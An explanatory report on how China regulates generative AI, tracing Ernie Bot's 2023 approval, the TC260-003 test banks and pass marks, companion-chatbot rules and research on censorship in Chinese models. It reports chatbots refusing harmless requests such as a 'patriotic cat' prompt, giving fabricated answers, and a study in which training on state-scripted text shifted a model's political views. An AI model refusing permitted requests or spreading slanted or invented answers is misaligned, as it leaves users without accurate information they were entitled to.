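The public record covers only part of what Baidu did before it opened Ernie Bot on 31 August 2023, and the rest has to be inferred from the rules.

The first step was the training data. MERICS pointed out that February that Baidu had plenty of text to train on because it ran China's most-used search engine. Article 7 required Baidu to use data from lawful sources, respect copyright and get consent for personal information where the law required it. Baidu presumably checked its data against these requirements, but it had trained the first version before the rules existed, so some of the checking would have come afterwards.

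Testing is the best documented step. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March with recorded videos instead of a live demonstration. Investors were unimpressed, and the company's value fell by 3 billion dollars, according to Taylor (2023) in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*. Only 650 business partners had access codes then, according to Irene Zhang (2023) of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The chatbot remained invitation-only for more than five months. Baidu very probably used that time to improve its answers to political questions as well as its arithmetic, but this too is an inference.

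The next two steps, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, are also inferred. Article 17 requires both from any generative AI service that could influence or mobilise the public, and a chatbot open to everyone in China plainly could. The assessment and the filing follow procedures that already applied to other online services.

The last step before release was the generative AI service filing, which does not appear in the Interim Measures. Algorithm filing is a registration after launch, but for public chatbots the CAC added a second procedure that covers the finished product before launch. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office and submits its assessment, its rules for data labelers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also question the model and can delay its release. A 2024 technical standard later set out the tests in detail.

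The requirement may be called a "filing" for a legal reason. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministries to create new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are ministerial rules, so a formal permit for chatbots would have required a higher-level law. Companies still had to treat the filing as a permit.

The outcome of this procedure is documented for Baidu, but not what the procedure involved. Writing days after the release, Irene Zhang (2023) still called official approval the likely explanation in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*. A later MERICS comment includes Ernie Bot among the first eight models the authorities approved that August. Two younger companies, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, opened their chatbots on the same day as Baidu.

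The dates suggest that the authorities were in a hurry. Ernie Bot came out only twelve working days after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, whereas officials can take 30 working days to process an ordinary algorithm filing. They had almost certainly begun to examine the models before the rules were in force.

### What journalists found when they tested it

Baidu counted 33.42 million questions to Ernie Bot in the first 24 hours. The chatbot often responded to sensitive questions by suggesting another topic, according to The Ghana Report's *China’s new chatbot has a censorship problem*. In an earlier test by The Washington Post, cited by The China Project, a sensitive question ended the conversation and left only a button for starting a new one. The New York Times questioned Ernie Bot in July for *What Happens When You Ask a Chinese Chatbot About Taiwan?* (2023). According to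 Mind Matters' *China’s Chatbot Toes the Party Line* (2023), which apparently summarises the same test, Ernie Bot restarted when asked about 4 June 1989 and gave the Party's position on Taiwan.

Ernie Bot answered questions on some subjects at length. Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023) reports that, when asked about Xinjiang, it praised the "training centres" for teaching people about the law and the harm of extremism. It added that some people believed the centres were compulsory, but said there was no official confirmation of this. No official spokesperson would have mentioned that belief unprompted. This small slip shows how a model trained to give the official line can depart from it when generating its own wording.

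Ernie Bot also blocked politically harmless requests. *AI with Chinese characteristics* describes how it rejected a prompt about a "patriotic cat". The article adds that users might fear being reported for asking the wrong thing. That fear had some basis, because under Article 14 of the measures, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities.

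Each test used a few questions chosen to cause trouble, so the tests show what Ernie Bot could refuse or repeat, but not how often it did so. They also offer some clues about the methods. A conversation that suddenly ends suggests a filter outside the model, as does what happened to the cat. The fluent paragraph on Xinjiang more likely came from the training.

### Whether the rules held companies back

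Several observers thought such duties would seriously hurt Chinese companies. The economist Stephen Roach (2023), in *The AI moment of truth for Chinese censorship*, argued that censorship narrows the information a model can learn from, and that this could make China lose its contest with the United States. Kai Wang, an analyst at Morningstar, warned in *AI with Chinese characteristics* that the costs of censorship and compliance would add up. Paul Triolo, in The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* (2023), listed both regulation and American export controls on chips as burdens, though he thought the export controls might make Chinese companies stronger in the end.

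Angela Zhang, the legal scholar who had called the earlier crackdown a volatile policy swing, takes nearly the opposite view. In her account, the Interim Measures do little to protect the Chinese public. Their main effect is to show companies, investors and local officials that the state wants the industry to grow, and to get them all working toward that goal. Investors needed such a signal after two years of crackdowns. She thinks this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American rivals, at the risk of accidents that stricter regulation might have prevented. Robin Li also saw the rules as supportive, and told investors in August 2023 that they were "more pro-innovation than regulation".

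Most of the changes since April support Zhang's argument, as does the speed of the first approvals. Her argument is weaker on political content. A company gains nothing from being held responsible for every sentence its chatbot writes about Xi, and a procedure that can delay a launch indefinitely is more than a signal. In the MERICS comment, Chang also links China's late start in language models to heavy regulatory requirements.

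It is hard to say how much the rules delayed Baidu. It released Ernie Bot five and a half months after presenting it, but the presentation used recorded videos, so the product probably still needed work. The wait also hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company, because Baidu's strongest foreign competitor was shut out of China. Article 20 of the Interim Measures allows the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

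In his chapter for Arcesati and colleagues, von Carnap writes that the authorities regulate heavily whatever could affect social or political stability, and otherwise give Chinese internet companies room to innovate, protected from foreign competition, as long as they don't become too independent. He did not apply this description to chatbots, but it fits this arrangement well. It also explains the dispute, since the critics were looking mainly at the heavy regulation and Zhang at the room to innovate. Roach's prediction looks doubtful too, because a state that wants its companies to succeed can ease the burden wherever its own stability is not at stake. Chang criticizes the slow start but adds that China "has made much progress since".

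## How the rules and the chatbots have developed since 2024

When Ernie Bot opened to the public, its answers had to uphold core socialist values, but the Interim Measures did not explain how to measure that. On 29 February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published methods for doing so in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI helped draft it. A company that files a generative AI service should test it by these methods and submit a report, which the head of the company and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters must sign.

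### From principles to pass marks

TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values and closely follow the prohibitions in the Interim Measures, so in testing, the Party's twelve values amount to a list of banned content. The others include nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights such as defamation. The last two are kinds of poor answer, which count only in sensitive uses such as medical information.

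The company writes its own exam. It should have at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each risk to do with core values or discrimination and 20 or more for each of the rest. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides what the other 870 questions cover. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, 500 that it should not refuse, and a list of 10,000 banned keywords, which it should update every week. These sizes are recommendations, but the pass marks are binding:

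| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
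| Questions it should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

In the fourth test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 forbidden questions, so it may answer up to 15. A model that would answer 5 percent of the forbidden questions in a very large bank would answer 15 in a random sample of 300 on average, but by chance it would often answer more, and it would pass only about 57 percent of the time. A model that answers 3 percent would pass about 98 percent of the time, and one that answers 8 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time. A company that wants to be sure of passing therefore needs a model that stays well below the official limit of 5 percent.

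A chatbot can't pass by refusing everything, because the fifth and last test allows at most 15 refusals in 300 permitted questions, which must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever politics came up, as Ernie Bot often did in 2023, could pass the fourth test but fail the fifth. But the company also decides which bank a question belongs in, so it can put an awkward question about 1989 in the bank of questions to refuse.

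The 90 percent mark for answers is less lenient than it looks because it applies before any filtering. The model may produce subversion or slander in 100 of 1,000 answers, but the company can still block those answers before they reach the user.

A national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same 31 risks and pass marks as TC260-003. It mostly adds instructions for checking compliance, such as how many records an assessor should sample and what they should show. It also covers models that run on a phone. The new standard is looser in a few places. Under TC260-003, companies were to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or negative content three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies can now choose the numbers. The 2024 document also included a request, with no test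 attached, that companies watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons. The new standard omits this request.

DeepSeek, the company behind China's best-known open models, was among the drafters this time. The standard is formally only recommended, according to a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), but the standard's introduction says it supports filing, so a company would take a risk by ignoring it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

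### Labels and companion chatbots

The deep synthesis provisions had required companies to label generated content since 2023 but gave little detail on what the labels should look like. A mandatory standard, in force since 1 September 2025, sets the format of both the visible labels and the hidden ones in a file's metadata, as Tech Jacks Solutions explains. By February 2026 the CAC was cracking down on false information spread without such labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

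The rules on companion chatbots, which imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, went from a draft in December 2025 to a final text within four months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to a Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They do not cover customer service, education and other task-oriented uses. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that platforms must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, step in when someone shows signs of dependence, and intervene in a crisis. The article also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The rules ban virtual romantic partners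 and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

Like the rules on recommendation algorithms, the rules on companion services protect both users from companies and the state from its critics. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) lists subversion and separatism first among the banned conduct, before self-harm, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. Security assessments are still required, but the thresholds are now specific. The 2018 rules called for a new assessment when a service's users rose "markedly". A companion service needs one before launch and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

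*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created characters from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, before the rules took effect. The companies probably did not want to be held responsible for what huge numbers of these characters might say.

### The filing count and what it leaves out

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed the generative AI service filing for 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions had completed a simpler registration with the CAC's local offices, which is open to products that run on a model someone else has already filed. At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the full filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge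 in 2025* (2026). Companies completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025.

The latest batch, from September and October, includes one companion chatbot. Foreign companies can also complete filings. Apple had done so by early November to extend Apple Intelligence to iPads and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

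The CAC's notice gives no number for applications that officials rejected or delayed, or that companies abandoned, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it. A February 2024 report by Brussee and von Carnap helps explain why these figures are missing. China's disclosure regulations apply to administrative bodies but not Party bodies, so they don't cover the CAC, and they also exempt internal procedures. Brussee and von Carnap found that the authorities are fairly open about rules that companies need to know to comply, but secretive about how officials do their work.

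The filing of chatbots fits this pattern closely. Anyone can read the pass marks, but outsiders don't learn what officials asked a particular model or why they delayed it. Brussee and von Carnap's figures come mainly from six provinces and the State Council, which published 88 percent of its policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. They did not study AI filings, but they found that restrictions seemed to be growing fastest in technology policy.

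The report mentions AI once, saying that the state holds platforms responsible for all content, including "AI-generated content". Von Carnap appears to have published nothing mainly about AI since his November 2023 report with Arcesati and colleagues.

### How Chinese and American models answer political questions

Since the CAC does not publish its test results, researchers have had to question the models themselves. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese: 2023 versions of Ernie Bot, Baichuan and Zhipu's ChatGLM, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The other five were American models from OpenAI and Meta. Pan and Xu drew up the questions in June 2023, before the final Interim Measures came out. The questions concerned events that censors had removed from social media,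 cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations and in random order.

When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

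Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested by the authorities. DeepSeek had the highest rate of such answers, at about 22 percent. Baichuan and ChatGLM were at 8 percent, within the 6 to 10 percent range of the American models. Baichuan's figure probably makes it look more accurate than it is, because it had already declined most of the questions. Some wrong answers disputed the question, others evaded it, and a few were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

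Two of Pan and Xu's findings make explanations other than censorship less likely. First, the language of the question made far less difference than the country a model came from. If the gap came from Chinese training data, which has holes left by decades of deletions, the models should refuse much less in English. (Pan and Xu did not test Ernie Bot in English.) Second, the gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. If weaker technology or different customers explained it, the Chinese models should do about as badly on harmless subjects.

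Given these checks, deliberate restriction is the most likely main cause, but Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish that the Interim Measures were responsible. Their best clue is ChatGLM, which refused least and was the only Chinese model released before the measures took effect. But it is a single model, and its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate just as well. Companies used to censoring search results and posts might also have restricted their chatbots without any new rules. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the Chinese refusal rates as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM, the one model that bears on whether the measures had an effect.

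The true level of censorship may be higher than these figures, because Pan and Xu tested the models through their APIs rather than the consumer apps. When they tried the apps by hand, they found that a service could also shut down and delete a whole conversation. Some refusals had no obvious political reason. For example, DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

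### Newer tests and open weights

A model can also take the state's side in a full answer, which is harder to count than a refusal. When the testers in *DeepSeek for healthcare* asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek supported suppressing the parents who had protested. It also defended limits on press coverage, saying false information might cause panic. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of slant on a larger scale in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, then judged how favourable each description was. The results differed by region. They also differed among Chinese models depending on whether their makers were aiming at users at home or abroad, so a company's market seems to matter as well as its nationality.

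Training text can bias a model even when no regulator is involved. In an experiment reported by Fortune (2026), researchers gave a model extra training on text scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers described China as an autocracy before the training and as democratic after 64,000 examples. The researchers also asked commercial models political questions in Chinese and English. Answers from Claude Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 68.8 percent of the time. No Chinese rule requires this of Anthropic, so the likely source is the Chinese text in the model's training data. The same effect may explain some of the slant in Chinese models, but it hardly explains their refusals, since the American models in Pan and Xu's test almost never refused.

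The difference between training and filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and adapt. The filters around a chatbot stay on the company's servers, but whatever the model learned in training comes with the download. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own use, and found that some, but not all, still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. A Japanese customer may not know that a product uses a Chinese model, and would have little reason to check.

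### Strict rules and strong models

These controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building the leading open-weight models. Pan and Xu date the breakthrough to January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 matched the most advanced American models at a fraction of the cost. Critics such as Stephen Roach did not expect this. He warned in 2023 that censorship could make China lose the race.

One reply is that the state has enforced its rules selectively. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes control and growth as competing aims, with the balance between them depending on how China's leaders see the country's technological and economic position. On this view, officials loosen control when they think China is behind, which would fit the softening of the generative AI rules in the months after ChatGPT's release. MERICS likewise describes policies that allow "an active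 and open field in software".

Officials seem to be selective by subject, though, and not to be lenient about political content. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams that audited models mainly for their answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, well after DeepSeek's success, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. The CAC reported that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive content. There is much less evidence on how often officials overlook breaches of the rules on copyright or accuracy, and the CAC does not have to disclose how often this happens.

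These models may have succeeded without much leniency. The tests in TC260-003 cover what a model must not say and have little to do with the mathematics and programming on which developers compete. The exemption in the Interim Measures also lets a company leave most of the political requirements until just before release. The rules even help the developers of approved models a little, because TC260-003 requires anyone who builds a public service on another company's model to choose one that has been through the filing. DeepSeek became one of the world's strongest developers with a model that refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's questions. Roach was wrong about the harm to Chinese companies, but censorship still leaves their users with false answers or none at all.
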